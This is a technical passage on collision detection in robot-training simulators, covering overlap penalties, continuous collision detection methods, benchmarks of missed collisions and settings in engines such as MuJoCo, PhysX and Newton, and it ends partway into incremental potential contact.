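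In the second stage, training continued with solid obstacles and without the overlap penalty. The table compares this method with training on solid obstacles from the start, for policies that receive exact measurements of the obstacle. Each figure is an average over three seeds, with 100 simulated trials per seed.

| Skill | Solid from the start | Penetrable first, then solid |
|---|---|---|
| Climbing | 0% | 95% |
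| Leaping | 0% | 82% |
| Crawling | 93% | 100% |
| Squeezing through slits | 86% | 100% |

The benefit is greatest for skills a robot is least likely to discover by chance. Zhuang and colleagues then trained a single policy to imitate these specialists using a depth camera. On a real Unitree A1, it climbed a 40 cm obstacle in 80 percent of trials, so it no longer depended on overlap. They did not compare it with a policy that skipped the second stage, so the results do not show how much overlap would have remained with the penalty alone.

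The second stage is possible because the designer controls the overlap and can turn it off. In *IndustReal*, overlap came from the simulator's limits. No setting would have made the parts perfectly solid at that speed, so *IndustReal* discarded the affected episodes instead.

### Assembly training in 2026

Two assembly systems from autumn 2026 train without an overlap term in the reward. They rely on other safeguards, some of which were not designed to address overlap.

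*InsertAnything* (Ma, Meng and colleagues, 2026) still trains in Factory, now within Isaac Lab, on holes with clearances from 2 mm down to 0.02 mm. Its reward has separate terms for sideways position, rotation and depth. The depth term grows as the peg gets closer to the hole's axis, and for pegs that are not round it stays at zero until the rotation is nearly right. A peg forced down beside the hole therefore earns little, but the reward does not protect against small overlaps, because at a clearance of 0.02 mm a peg can be inside the wall while its sideways error is almost zero.

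The strongest evidence comes from tests on hardware, where policies that sensed force on the fingertips succeeded in 75 of 80 insertions at 0.02 mm across four shapes, compared with 45 of 80 for policies without force sensing. The policies must therefore have learned something that works with solid parts.

Bronars and colleagues put more effort into the simulated parts. Their generator preserves the exact clearance, and their simulation takes 1,000 time steps per second, so a peg moving at 10 cm/s travels only 0.1 mm per step. The reward consists of bonuses for success and for milestones such as the peg first entering the hole. For the policy they deployed on a real robot, the reward also penalizes high joint speeds and torques, which should discourage forceful pushing. During training, they vary how quickly the simulated contact pushes parts back, so a trick that relies on one particular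 softness would work in only some episodes.

That policy used only readings from the robot's joints, without a camera or a force sensor, and inserted real pegs in 173 of 237 trials. It succeeded 66 percent of the time with a peg that had 0.5 mm of clearance per side, a tighter fit than any in its training. A policy that had learned to push through the rim would probably have done much worse.

These two systems do not show that the field has abandoned overlap penalties. *Generalizable Robotic Insertion with World Models* (2026) suggests that they might be uncommon partly because building simulations that closely match a real setup takes so much work that learning algorithms for assembly have received less attention. Better simulated parts and overlap checks can also be used together. A training program could record the deepest overlap in each episode without adding it to the reward, so an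 engineer could see whether a rising success rate came with deeper overlaps before trying the policy on a robot.

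## Continuous collision detection: how it works and what it misses

*IndustReal* and the parkour training deal with overlap after it has happened, while continuous collision detection aims to prevent it by testing for contact along the motion between two time steps. Some engines compute the time of impact, when two bodies first touch, and stop the bodies there. Others list possible contacts at the start of the step and let the solver slow the bodies down before they meet.

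### Sweeping a ball into a wall

Take the ball of radius 2 cm, the wall 1 cm thick and the speed of 6 m/s from the tunneling example, again at 60 steps a second. The ball's center starts 4 cm in front of the near face and would end the step 6 cm behind it, so discrete collision detection finds no overlap at either check. A sweep handles the same step as follows:

1. The engine wraps a box around the whole movement, from 6 cm in front of the near face to 8 cm behind it. The box overlaps the wall, so the pair stays on the list.
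2. It measures the gap between the ball and the plane of the near face at the start of the step, $g_0$ = 2 cm.
3. It measures the same gap at the end, ignoring the far face, and gets $g_1$ = −8 cm.
4. The gap shrinks at a constant rate, so it reaches zero after this fraction of the step:

$$s = \frac{g_0}{g_0 - g_1} = \frac{2}{2 + 8} = 0.2.$$

5. The engine moves the ball to that point, 3.3 ms into the step, and computes the impact there.

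The formula does not include the wall's thickness, so the sweep works equally well for a single triangle, and at any speed. If the wall has edges, the engine must also check that the ball meets the face itself. A ball that misses the face may still hit an edge or a corner.

For two balls, the engine solves a quadratic equation for the time when the distance between their centers equals the sum of their radii. The smaller solution is the time of impact, and if there is no real solution, the balls miss. The two balls from the earlier example, whose centers would pass 3 cm apart, first touch 2.6 cm before their closest approach. The sweep finds this contact no matter how far the balls travel per step.

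Some engines replace the sweep with a ray, a line without width. Catto used rays in the game *Tomb Raider: Legend* and had to limit how long and thin objects could be, because long objects still tunneled. NVIDIA supplies sample code that casts a ray from the center of each shape after the step. If the ray shows that a body has tunneled, the code moves the body back until it overlaps the obstacle, and ordinary contact pushes it out in the next step. A small body can still tunnel if the ray passes through a crack between triangles or a keyhole.

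### Time dropped after the impact

When the ball reaches the wall, 13.3 ms of the step remain. By default, PhysX makes one pass, which moves each body to its first impact and drops the remaining time. The ball therefore ends the step touching the wall and starts its return in the next one. If it rebounds at half its speed, a second pass would move it 4 cm back from the wall within the same step.

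If impacts happen at random times, each one delays the ball by half a step on average, or 8.3 ms. A ball that bounces three times before a robot catches it would arrive about 25 ms late. A policy trained on such bounces could learn to close the gripper too late for a real ball.

Running more CCD passes loses less simulated time but takes more computation. A body can also hit the same object several times in one step. PhysX reports only the first of these impacts by default, so a complete contact log requires turning on reporting for the others.

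Two other PhysX settings trade accuracy for speed or smoothness. One sets how far a pass moves a body forward, and NVIDIA warns that raising it can make tunneling more likely. The other skips a second sweep after a ricochet, so two moving bodies may pass through each other, though they still cannot pass through fixed objects.

### Conservative advancement

A straight-line sweep ignores rotation. Conservative advancement can account for rotation because it needs only the current distance between two bodies and an upper bound on how fast that distance can shrink. The engine divides the distance by the bound to get a time during which the bodies cannot touch, advances by that time, then measures the distance again and repeats. *Exact Collision Gradients for Ellipsoids in Differentiable Simulation* (2026) explains that no step can pass the first contact because the distance never shrinks faster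 than the bound.

Catto gives the formula for two rotating bodies:

$$\Delta t = \frac{|d|}{v_d + |\omega_1|\,r_1 + |\omega_2|\,r_2},$$

where $|d|$ is the distance, $v_d$ is the speed at which the centers approach along the line of that distance, $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$ are the rates of rotation, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the distances from each center to the body's furthest point.

The rod from the tunneling section is a good test. It is 0.5 m long and 2 cm thick, and it turns about one end at 20 rad/s, so its tip moves at 10 m/s. Here the tip is rounded, and a round peg 1 cm wide stands 40 cm from the pivot. The rod starts 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) from the peg and turns 19 degrees in one step. Discrete detection misses the collision because the rod is 6.4 cm clear of the peg before the step and 3.8 cm clear on the other side after it.

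The pivot does not move, so the bound is the speed of the tip, 10 m/s. The first three iterations are:

| Iteration | Gap | Time advanced (gap ÷ 10 m/s) | Total time | Gap afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.5 mm | 6.45 ms | 6.45 ms | 13.4 mm |
| 2 | 13.4 mm | 1.34 ms | 7.79 ms | 2.7 mm |
| 3 | 2.7 mm | 0.27 ms | 8.06 ms | 0.5 mm |

The true time of impact is 8.12 ms. The part of the rod that hits the peg moves at 8 m/s, not 10, so each iteration closes about 80 percent of the remaining gap.

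The method slows down when the bound is much higher than the actual approach speed. If the peg stood 5 cm from the pivot, the rod would approach it at only about 1 m/s, and each iteration would close about a tenth of the gap. Shrinking the gap by a factor of 1,000 takes five iterations with the peg in its original position and about 70 with it at 5 cm. Catto describes a worse case, in which a triangle turns about a corner that hovers just above the floor. The corner never gets closer, but its tiny distance from the floor limits every step until another corner swings down. Halving that distance doubles the number of iterations, and Catto found many cases that needed hundreds.

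Catto's alternative lets the measured distance become negative. The program uses GJK to find the closest parts of the two shapes and places a plane between them. It then finds the point that lies furthest beyond the plane at the end of the step. That point started on the correct side, so it must have crossed the plane during the step, and the program finds the time of crossing by repeatedly halving the interval. Ten halvings narrow the time to a thousandth of a step, in which a body at 6 m/s moves about 0.1 mm. If the plane is the wrong one, for example because the point passes beyond the end of the face, the program finds new closest parts and repeats the search.

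Because this search starts from the positions at the end of the step, it misses the glancing collisions described earlier, in which a corner dips into a surface and comes out again. It also fails if the shapes already overlap when the step begins, in which case Catto uses discrete collision detection instead.

### Speculative contacts

In speculative methods, the engine starts each step by enlarging every body's contact offset according to its speed and rate of rotation, then lists all contacts within that distance. The solver applies the rule given earlier for contacts at a distance, so no body can travel farther than the gap in one step. These methods do not compute a time of impact.

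For the ball at 6 m/s, the engine checks for contacts up to 10 cm ahead and finds the wall 2 cm away. The solver slows the ball to 1.2 m/s, the speed at which it covers 2 cm in one step, so the ball reaches the wall at the end of the step. This makes bouncing harder to simulate. If the ball should rebound at half its original speed, the engine has to store the 6 m/s, or the ball will leave at 0.6 m/s instead of 3 m/s.

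Speculative contacts suit engines that compute many bodies in parallel. In Box2D (2023), a post about plans for version 3.0 of the engine, Catto explained that handling a single fast body with sub-steps could force the whole simulation to run serially. Photon's *Continuous Collision Detection (CCD)*, from the manual of a multiplayer game engine, lists parallel computation and good handling of rotation as the reasons for using speculative contacts.

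The main drawback is the ghost collision, in which a body reacts to something it would never have hit. Suppose the ball flies horizontally at 6 m/s toward a low box. The nearest corner is 6 cm ahead of the ball's center and 3 cm below it, so the ball would pass 1 cm above the corner. The straight-line gap to the corner is 4.7 cm, and the normal points up and backward, from the corner to the ball's center. The solver treats the corner as an endless ramp perpendicular to this normal. The ball approaches the ramp at 5.4 m/s, but the rule allows only 2.8 m/s. After the correction, the ball moves forward at 3.7 m/s and upward at 1.1 m/s, although it hasn't touched anything.

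Unity's *Continuous collision detection (CCD)* shows a sphere that jumps because of a ghost collision, and warns that fast objects can slide along the facets of a surface and jump up. A ghost collision is a kind of false contact, so a controller could in principle learn to use it. In the example above, a robot would gain height by throwing a ball just over a corner.

Speculative contacts can also miss collisions, because the engine chooses the contacts before the solver runs. If the solver speeds a body up during the step, the body may travel beyond the region the engine searched. In an extreme case, the can that PhysX ejected from a basket went from 0.2 m/s, or 0.8 mm per step, to 22 m/s, or 88 mm per step. With speculative contacts on, a thin wall 5 cm away would have been outside the searched region, and the can could have gone through it. Unity gives a milder example, in which a rotating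 stick knocks a sphere through a nearby box.

Box2D 3.0 combines speculative contacts with time-of-impact calculations. According to the release announcement (Box2D, 2024), this seems to prevent almost all tunneling of moving bodies through fixed ones. For bodies marked as bullets, it also works against other moving bodies, but less robustly. PhysX has allowed both methods on the same body since version 5, and NVIDIA reports that this often combines their advantages.

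### Moving triangles

Simulators represent the surfaces of cloth, soft bodies and detailed parts as triangles, and a continuous test must cover every pair of triangles that might meet. Most methods assume that each vertex, or corner, moves in a straight line at constant speed during the time step. The first contact between two triangles is then either a vertex hitting a face or an edge hitting an edge. The edge-edge test is necessary because two crossed needles can touch far from any vertex.

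Let a vertex $p$ and a triangle with corners $a$, $b$ and $c$ all move with time $t$, which runs from 0 to 1 over the step. Any point of the triangle is a weighted average of its corners, so the vertex touches the triangle when

$$p(t) = (1-u-v)\,a(t) + u\,b(t) + v\,c(t),$$

with $u$ and $v$ at least 0 and $u + v$ at most 1. For edges from $p_1$ to $p_2$ and from $p_3$ to $p_4$, the condition is

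$$(1-u)\,p_1(t) + u\,p_2(t) = (1-v)\,p_3(t) + v\,p_4(t),$$

with $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1. Each condition is three equations, one per coordinate, in the three unknowns $t$, $u$ and $v$. Finding a collision therefore means finding a root, a set of values that makes the two sides equal.

Many programs simplify the problem by using the fact that four points must lie in one plane when a vertex touches a triangle or two edges touch. For a vertex and a triangle this gives

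$$\big[(b-a)\times(c-a)\big]\cdot(p-a) = 0.$$

Each of the three factors changes linearly with time, so the product is a cubic equation in $t$ alone. The program solves the cubic and checks whether the vertex was inside the triangle at the time it finds.

For example, let a triangle with corners (0,0,0), (1,0,0) and (0,1,0) stay still while a vertex falls from (0.2, 0.2, 0.3) to (0.2, 0.2, −0.7). The equation reduces to $0.3 - t = 0$, so the vertex reaches the plane at $t = 0.3$. At that time $u = v = 0.2$, so the vertex is inside the triangle and the program reports a collision. A vertex that falls between the same heights at $x = y = 0.8$ crosses the plane at the same time, but it misses the triangle because $u + v = 1.6$, which is greater than 1.

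Points on a rotating body move along arcs, so straight paths only approximate their motion. The tip of the rod in the earlier example turns 19 degrees in one step, and the straight line between its two positions passes up to 7 mm inside the arc. A test with straight paths would miss a peg that only the last few millimeters of the rod would hit.

### Why rounding loses collisions

The equations have exact solutions, but computers store numbers with a limited number of digits. Consider a graze, in which a vertex just touches the plane of a moving triangle and moves away again. Near that moment the curve could look like

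$$(t - 0.352)^2 = t^2 - 0.704\,t + 0.123904,$$

which touches zero once, at $t = 0.352$. A program that kept three digits would store the last number as 0.124. The curve would then stay above zero everywhere, and the program would report no collision. Real programs keep about 16 digits, so the error is far smaller, but it can still remove a root.

A small rounding error in $t$ can also make the inside-triangle check miss a collision. If a vertex hits the edge shared by two triangles, the error can place it slightly outside both, so that it passes between them. If all the motion is within a single plane, the four points are coplanar at every moment, so the cubic is zero throughout and cannot identify the time of impact.

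Programmers usually add a tolerance that counts near misses as collisions. *Efficient Geometrically Exact Continuous Collision Detection* reports that the cubic method can miss collisions or report false ones even after the user tunes the tolerance for each simulation. It proposes calculating exactly whether the number of roots is odd or even, on the grounds that a robust simulation needs only this information.

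### The benchmark of 60 million queries

Wang, Ferguson and colleagues (2020), in *A Large Scale Benchmark and an Inclusion-Based Algorithm for Continuous Collision Detection*, measured how often such methods fail. A query is one pair, either a vertex and a face or two edges, with its positions at the start and end of a step. They built two sets:

- The simulation set has about 18 million vertex-face and 41 million edge-edge queries. They come from four simulations of elastic bodies: two colliding cow heads, a falling chain of rings, a twisting mat and a golf ball that hits a wall at high speed.
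- The handcrafted set has about 12,000 vertex-face and 15,000 edge-edge queries, many of them chosen to be difficult, such as near misses, motion within one plane and pairs that touch two or three times in a step.

They computed the correct answers symbolically with Mathematica, which takes several seconds per query. The table gives results for seven methods, summed over the two query types in the simulation set. A missed collision is a false negative, and a false collision is a false positive.

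| Method | Missed, simulation set | False, simulation set | Missed, handcrafted vertex-face queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic solver with a tolerance | 7,501 | 0 | 70 |
| TightCCD | 0 | 177,915 | 0 |
| Bernstein sign classification | 27 | 27,608 | 13 |
| Odd or even number of roots, exact arithmetic | 7 | 0 | 5 |
| Interval search over time | 0 | 16,799 | 0 |
| Interval search over $t$, $u$ and $v$ | 0 | 73 | 0 |
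| Wang and colleagues' own method | 0 | 19 | 0 |

The cubic solver, which Wang and colleagues call a very popular choice, missed a collision in about one of every 8,000 queries. The share of real collisions it missed must be higher, because many queries contain no collision. TightCCD missed none, but it reports a collision whenever two shapes move within the same plane, even if they are far apart.

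Whether the odd-or-even method's seven misses count as errors depends on how a collision is defined. If a vertex passes through a triangle and returns within the same step, there are two roots. The method treats an even number as no collision, and the vertex does end the step on the side where it started. A program that only has to keep surfaces from crossing could accept this, but one that needs the time and force of the impact could not.

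One method reports contact when surfaces come within a small distance of each other, and its accuracy is sensitive to this tolerance. It missed one collision in the simulation set with a distance of $10^{-8}$, about 25,000 with $10^{-2}$, and about 24,000 with $10^{-100}$.

Interval search avoids these misses by ruling out times when no contact is possible. The falling vertex in the example has height $0.3 - t$. Between $t = 0.5$ and 1, the height ranges from −0.2 to −0.7, which excludes zero, so the program discards that half of the step. Between 0 and 0.5, it ranges from 0.3 to −0.2, which includes zero, so the program splits the interval again. It discards 0 to 0.25 and keeps 0.25 to 0.5. When an interval is small enough, the program returns its starting time, which is never later than the impact. The full method also divides $u$ and $v$ this way.

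Wang and colleagues widen each range by a proven limit on the rounding error, so any mistake produces a false collision rather than a missed one. Their version also computes the ranges much faster. On the edge-edge queries, it took 0.78 microseconds on average, compared with 216 for the older interval search and 0.23 for the cubic solver.

Keeping a small gap between bodies also prevents them from getting stuck. If a body stops exactly at the surface, the next sweep returns a time of impact of zero whichever way the body tries to move. According to *Convex Collision-Free Regions* (2026), early methods aimed for the exact time of impact, while later conservative ones enforce a small guaranteed distance to prevent overlap more reliably.

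### A later comparison

In *Time of Impact Dataset for Continuous Collision Detection*, Belgrod, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested methods on complete scenes, including the broad phase. They call a method conservative if it never misses a collision, even if it reports false ones, and approximate if it detects most collisions but may miss some. Their dataset has more than 4 million collisions from five scenes of cloth, elastic bodies and large numbers of balls.

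Belgrod and colleagues compared the method from the earlier benchmark, now called Tight-Inclusion, with Additive CCD, a form of conservative advancement for triangles. Additive CCD missed 2,470 collisions in a scene of cloth in a funnel and 258,080 in the scene of many balls, but none in the other three scenes. Tight-Inclusion missed none in any scene. Conservative advancement would not miss collisions in exact arithmetic, so they suspect rounding errors in the distance calculation, which involves square roots. If the computed distance is slightly too large, a step can go past the contact.

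The broad phase of six public programs also missed collisions, even after Belgrod and colleagues enlarged every bounding box by 1 percent. Two of the programs missed collisions partly because they stored pairs in a fixed-size list and dropped any further pairs once it was full.

Several of the same researchers worked on both comparisons, and each paper presents its own new method. The exact answers make the counts of missed collisions hard to dispute, but the counts depend on the choice of scenes, as the three scenes without misses show. The scenes also differ from typical robot training, where most engines test convex shapes rather than every triangle.

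A solver that pushes overlapping bodies apart can often recover from a missed collision, but an intersection-free solver cannot, because it requires that bodies never overlap. Wang and colleagues show one such simulation that sticks and eventually fails after a single missed collision.

### Motion and pairs outside the test

Some engines ignore rotation in their sweeps. According to Unity's *Sweep-based CCD*, the sweep modes are the most accurate but work only for linear movement. If a propeller spins in place, its center does not move, so the sweep has no length and finds no collision, however fast the tips are moving. Unity's example is a pinball flipper that passes through the ball. Speculative contacts can catch this collision, but according to Unity's *Speculative CCD*, this mode can also miss collisions and push bodies off course by detecting false ones.

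Collisions can still fail at speeds too low to trigger a sweep. PhysX sweeps a pair only if its relative speed exceeds a threshold computed from the two shapes. A threshold just low enough to prevent tunneling may be too high to prevent wrong-side resolution, which starts at half the speed at which tunneling does. If an engine sweeps the ball only when it moves more than its own diameter per step, or 2.4 m/s, a ball moving at 2 m/s is left to discrete detection. Without a contact offset, discrete detection sends a quarter of the balls at that speed out through the far face of the 1 cm wall. The default contact offset in PhysX prevents this particular failure by raising the safe speed to 3.9 m/s.

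PhysX uses only discrete detection for a pair unless the user turns on sweeps for the scene, the body and the pair. It also never sweeps two links against each other if they belong to the same articulation (the structure that represents a jointed robot). A fast robot hand could therefore tunnel through the robot's own forearm even with every setting on.

Trigger shapes, which report that a body has entered a region but do not push it, are another exception. PhysX leaves them out of its sweeps, so a fast ball can cross a thin trigger without being reported. A training program that uses the trigger to reward goals would miss some of the fastest shots. NVIDIA's workaround is an ordinary shape with special filter settings.

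Continuous collision detection does not fix errors in the collision shape, such as the missing cabinet panel and the invisible lid on the bowl, because it sweeps the same faulty geometry.

The table shows how the two common types of protection handle the failures described so far, assuming that the engine applies them to the pair in question.

| Failure | Linear sweep | Speculative contacts | Reason |
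|---|---|---|---|
| Tunneling in a straight line, including through single triangles | Prevents | Reduces | The solver can throw a body beyond the region searched for speculative contacts |
| Tunneling by rotation | Leaves unchanged | Reduces | Conservative advancement that includes rotation would prevent it |
| Wrong-side resolution after a fast approach | Prevents | Reduces | The contact starts while the body is still on its original side |
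| Energy gained from landing deep in the ground | Reduces | Reduces | The body stops near the surface, but the contact force may still be too strong |
| Contact too weak to resist a steady push | Leaves unchanged | Leaves unchanged | The engine already detects the contact |
| Overlap at the start of a scene | Leaves unchanged | Leaves unchanged | There is no first impact left to find |
| Missing or extra material in the collision shape | Leaves unchanged | Leaves unchanged | Both methods test the same shape |
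| False contact that ejects an object | Leaves unchanged | Leaves unchanged | Speculative contacts can add ghost collisions |
| Catching on internal edges | Leaves unchanged | Leaves unchanged | Speculative contacts can add jumps at the edges |
| Pairs excluded by a collision filter, including self-collision | Leaves unchanged | Leaves unchanged | The engine never tests the pair |

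## Which training simulators offer protection, and what it costs

None of the five engines below enables continuous collision detection by default. Unless the training script turns it on, the policy trains with discrete detection, and the only safeguards against tunneling are a short time step and any margin within which the engine creates contacts before surfaces touch.

| Engine | Version | Protection for fast bodies | Default | On graphics processors |
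|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo | Newer than 3.11.0 (27 July 2026) | Speculative contacts found by a sweep | Off | Test before relying on it |
| Newton | 1.1.0 | Early contacts within a fixed gap | On, 10 cm per shape | Yes |
| PhysX, used by Isaac Sim and Isaac Lab | 5 | Sweeps, speculative contacts, contact offset | Only the offset is on, 2 cm per shape | Offset yes, test the others |
| Genesis | 0.3.3 | None | None | None |
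| Bullet | PyBullet | Sweep of a sphere inside the body | Off | Runs on the CPU |

### MuJoCo

MuJoCo's `speculative` flag makes the engine sweep each fast shape along its current linear and angular velocity. According to MuJoCo's developers, the engine finds the time of impact by conservative advancement, which accounts for rotation. A ray test then discards the contact if another object is in between.

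As with other speculative contacts, the solver slows the shapes so they meet at the end of the step, which can make touch sensors respond one step early.

The flag covers planes, simple solids and convex meshes, but not height fields, signed distance fields or flexes, which are MuJoCo's deformable objects. It therefore does not protect a robot walking on rough terrain stored as a height field, or a peg whose hole is a signed distance field.

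MuJoCo's changelog does not list the flag among the changes in version 3.11.0, so that version and older ones probably lack it. GPU training uses separate implementations, MJX and MuJoCo Warp, the latter officially released with version 3.5.0 in February 2026. A team that trains in either should test the flag by firing a ball at a thin wall before relying on it. The function `mujoco.rollout` runs the ordinary engine on many CPU threads, so the flag should work there, but MuJoCo's developers warn that moving data between the CPU and GPU can slow down reinforcement learning.

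Soft contact sets a separate limit. A MuJoCo contact behaves roughly like a damped spring with a time constant $\tau$, which is 20 ms by default. If no other force acts, a body that arrives at speed $v$ sinks to a depth of about

$$d_{\max} = \frac{v\,\tau}{e}, \qquad e \approx 2.718.$$

At 6 m/s the ball would sink 4.4 cm into the wall. The ball has a radius of 2 cm and the wall is 1 cm thick, so once the ball has sunk 2.5 cm, its center passes the middle of the wall and the contact pushes it out the far side. A shorter time step does not help, because the contact is too soft for any speed above about 3.4 m/s. With $\tau$ = 4 ms the ball would sink only 9 mm, but stiffer contacts also push overlapping objects apart harder, as the tests with the can showed. The time constant may still matter with the speculative flag on, because the solver may barely slow the ball before it reaches the wall.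 With 2 ms steps the ball travels 12 mm per step, so if it starts a step 11 mm from the wall, it keeps 92 percent of its speed.

### Margin and gap changed meaning in 2026

The current definitions of margin and gap date from MuJoCo 3.9.0 (27 May 2026). Under the old definitions, contact forces started at the margin minus the gap.

The change can create a false contact in an old model. Suppose a box has a margin and a gap of 0.1 m each, and the floor has neither. Before the change, the floor began to push when the box touched it. In version 3.9.0, with the same model file, the floor begins to push when the box is 0.1 m away, so the box comes to rest in mid-air. Setting the margin to 0 and keeping the gap at 0.1 m fixes this. Models with the default gap of 0 behave as before.

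Since version 3.5.0, MuJoCo has added the margins of two shapes instead of using the larger one. Two shapes with 5 mm margins used to start pushing each other apart at a distance of 5 mm and now start at 10 mm.

The redesign aligned these definitions with Newton's, but a larger gap still has different effects in the two programs. In MuJoCo, it does not prevent tunneling, because contacts in the gap exert no force. A larger margin helps, but it leaves resting bodies farther apart by the same amount.

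### Newton

Newton's main defense against tunneling is the gap. Its developers advise users whose objects tunnel to increase the gap or divide each frame into more substeps. The default gap is 0.1 m per shape, so the engine lists contacts between shapes up to 0.2 m apart. By the formula for timely detection, $vh \le c + r + w/2$, the engine detects the ball's contact with the wall in time at speeds up to 13.5 m/s if it checks 60 times per second.

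Copying settings from an example can remove most of that protection. One of the manual's mesh examples sets the gap to 1 cm per shape, which lowers the safe speed to 2.7 m/s.

How often the simulator checks for collisions matters as much as the gap. Newton lets users run collision detection once per frame instead of in every substep, which saves a lot of time in scenes with detailed meshes. But $h$ in the formula is the time between collision checks, which may be longer than the solver's step. With a 1 cm gap, 60 frames a second and 10 substeps per frame, the safe speed is 27 m/s if Newton checks in every substep and 2.7 m/s if it checks once per frame. With one check per frame, adding substeps would not help if the check had missed the ball.

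Newton may also get speculative contacts. *Add support for speculative contacts* (nvtw, 2026), a draft change from April, calls them the easiest way to get a decent amount of continuous collision detection. It widens the search around each shape according to the shape's velocity, so that the search covers the whole interval until the next check.

Even if Newton adopts this, it may not reach every user. When Newton runs the MuJoCo Warp solver, it uses MuJoCo's contact generation by default instead of its own. Newton's collision settings take effect only if the user sets `use_mujoco_contacts=False` and passes in Newton's contacts.

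### PhysX, Genesis and Bullet

PhysX offers the most options for preventing tunneling, but its swept collision detection is off by default, so most training scenes in Isaac Sim and Isaac Lab depend on the contact offset.

In PhysX, some bodies pass through others at any speed. NVIDIA's *Known Physics Limitations* warns that soft bodies and particles fall through conveyor belts, and it recommends rigid bodies instead. PhysX does not produce contact reports for soft bodies or particles, so this failure does not appear in contact logs. According to the same page, PhysX also limits convex hulls on the GPU to 64 corners and 64 faces. A more accurate shape requires convex decomposition or a signed distance field, and both slow the simulation.

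Genesis checks for contact only at the current positions. For each pair of shapes, it stores the last direction that separated them and starts the next search from there, which might help it push a slow body back the way it came. This doesn't help with a fast ball, because Genesis discards the direction when the bounding boxes separate, and the ball's box may first touch the wall's when the ball is already halfway through. When one shape lies deep inside another, Genesis switches from MPR to a signed distance field, which gives a more reliable depth but no information about where the body came from.

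Bullet can sweep a sphere placed inside a moving body, but only when the body moves farther in one step than a set threshold. The default threshold is zero, which turns the sweep off. Parts of the body that stick out of the sphere, such as the tip of a rod, can still tunnel.

### Five remedies for one ball

Every engine allows some protection without a continuous collision test, because a user can always change the numbers in the formula. The table applies the remedies to the same ball at 6 m/s, assuming a contact stiff enough to stop the ball as soon as the engine detects the contact.

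| Remedy | Distance within which a check works | Longest time step | Steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller steps only | 2.5 cm | 4.2 ms | 240 |
| Wall 5 cm thick | 4.5 cm | 7.5 ms | 134 |
| Wall 16 cm thick | 10 cm | 16.7 ms | 60 |
| Contact offsets adding up to 4 cm | 6.5 cm | 10.8 ms | 93 |
| Contact offsets adding up to 7.5 cm | 10 cm | 16.7 ms | 60 |
| Speed limit of 3 m/s | 2.5 cm | 8.3 ms | 120 |
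| Speed limit of 1.5 m/s | 2.5 cm | 16.7 ms | 60 |
| Continuous sweep | Any | No limit from tunneling | No minimum |

**Smaller steps** are the most general remedy because they also help with rotation and soft contact forces, but they add the most computation. Running 240 steps per simulated second takes about four times as much physics computation as running 60. The fastest walking task in MuJoCo Playground ran at about 417,000 training steps per second, so a billion steps took 40 minutes. If physics accounted for all of that time, splitting each physics step into four would raise it to 2 hours and 40 minutes. Smaller steps can also make ejections faster.

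Thicker walls add almost no computation. They suit floors and the outer walls of a room, where nobody needs the space behind them. They don't suit small containers, because a 16 cm wall would fill most of a basket and a cup must keep its thin walls.

**A larger contact offset** leaves the shapes unchanged but gives the solver more work. In a large bin of balls 4 cm wide, stacked in a regular grid, each ball in the middle touches six others. With Newton's default of 20 cm between surfaces, it has 924 neighbors within range, which means 154 times as many contacts. A distance of 1 cm would bring the number back to six. In a bin like this, the distance should be the smallest that still catches the fastest ball.

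**Speed limits** are harmless on a motor if the real motor has the same limit, but on a free object they make its motion unrealistic. A ball dropped from 1 m should land after 0.45 seconds, but with a limit of 1.5 m/s it takes 0.74 seconds. A robot that learned to catch it in simulation would close its hand 0.29 seconds too late.

Continuous detection is the only remedy that works at any speed, for the pairs and motions it covers. In this example, it is worthwhile if each step takes less than four times as much compute. Unity describes its speculative mode as generally needing less compute than its sweep mode, but warns that fast objects may still tunnel. If a scene has a few fast objects, it makes sense to turn on sweeps for those alone, but thousands of slow objects don't justify them.

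Remedies can also be combined. A 5 cm wall with a 4 cm contact offset needs 71 steps per second, compared with 240 using smaller steps alone.

### Incremental potential contact

These remedies make an overlap less likely. Incremental potential contact (IPC), which Minchen Li and colleagues introduced in 2020, rules it out for the shapes in the model. It treats each time step as a search for the positions with the lowest total energy. In the version that Chen and colleagues use in Midas, the engine minimizes

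$$I(x) + h^2\big(\Psi(x) + B(x) + P(x)\big),$$

where $x$ holds the new positions of all the bodies. $I$ is lowest where the bodies would go if they kept their momentum, $\Psi$ is elastic energy, $B$ is the energy of contact and friction, and $P$ keeps joints within their limits.

The contact part of $B$ is a sum of barriers, one for each pair of surface elements that come close. For a gap $d$ the barrier is

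$$b(d) = \begin{cases} -(d-\hat d)^2 \,\ln\!\left(\dfrac{d}{\hat d}\right) & 0 < d < \hat d \\[4pt] 0 & d \ge \hat d, \end{cases}$$

multiplied by a stiffness. The distance $\hat d$ is where contact begins. The squared factor makes the force start gently at $\hat d$, and the logarithm makes the energy grow without limit as the gap closes. The force is the slope of the barrier, so it also grows without limit.

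The table gives the values for $\hat d$ = 1 mm. The last column assumes a stiffness at which a gap of half a millimeter produces a force of 10 newtons.

| Gap | Barrier $b$ (mm²) | Slope (mm) | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 mm | 0.17 | 1.19 | 10 N |
| 0.1 mm | 1.87 | 12.2 | 103 N |
| 0.01 mm | 4.51 | 107 | 898 N |

Pressing harder therefore narrows the gap but never closes it. When Chen and colleagues increased a simulated gripper's force tenfold, its jaws still did not enter the cup's thin wall.

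The barrier alone would not prevent tunneling. The engine finds the lowest energy by trying a series of moves, and a long move could jump from one side of a wall to the other, where the gap is large again and the barrier is zero. IPC therefore combines the barrier with a continuous check:

1. The simulation starts from positions without any intersection.
2. The engine proposes a move for all the bodies.
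3. A continuous check finds how far they can go along that move before any two surfaces touch.
4. The engine shortens the move to less than that, and shortens it further if the energy has not fallen.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the proposed moves are very small.

If the ball is 2 cm from the wall and the engine proposes a 10 cm move, the check shortens the move to less than 2 cm.

The continuous check runs in every repetition, which is one reason IPC is slow. In the benchmark of 60 million queries, the method that never missed a collision took 0.78 microseconds per edge-edge query. If a scene has 10,000 such pairs and the engine needs ten repetitions, the checks take 78 ms on one processor core. With a time step of 10 ms, the checks alone would make the simulation run almost eight times slower than real time.

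### From deformable bodies to rigid ones

The original IPC treats every object as deformable, so each corner of the mesh has three unknown coordinates. A gear with 1,000 corners has 3,000 unknowns, although a rigid gear needs only six: three for its position and three for its rotation.

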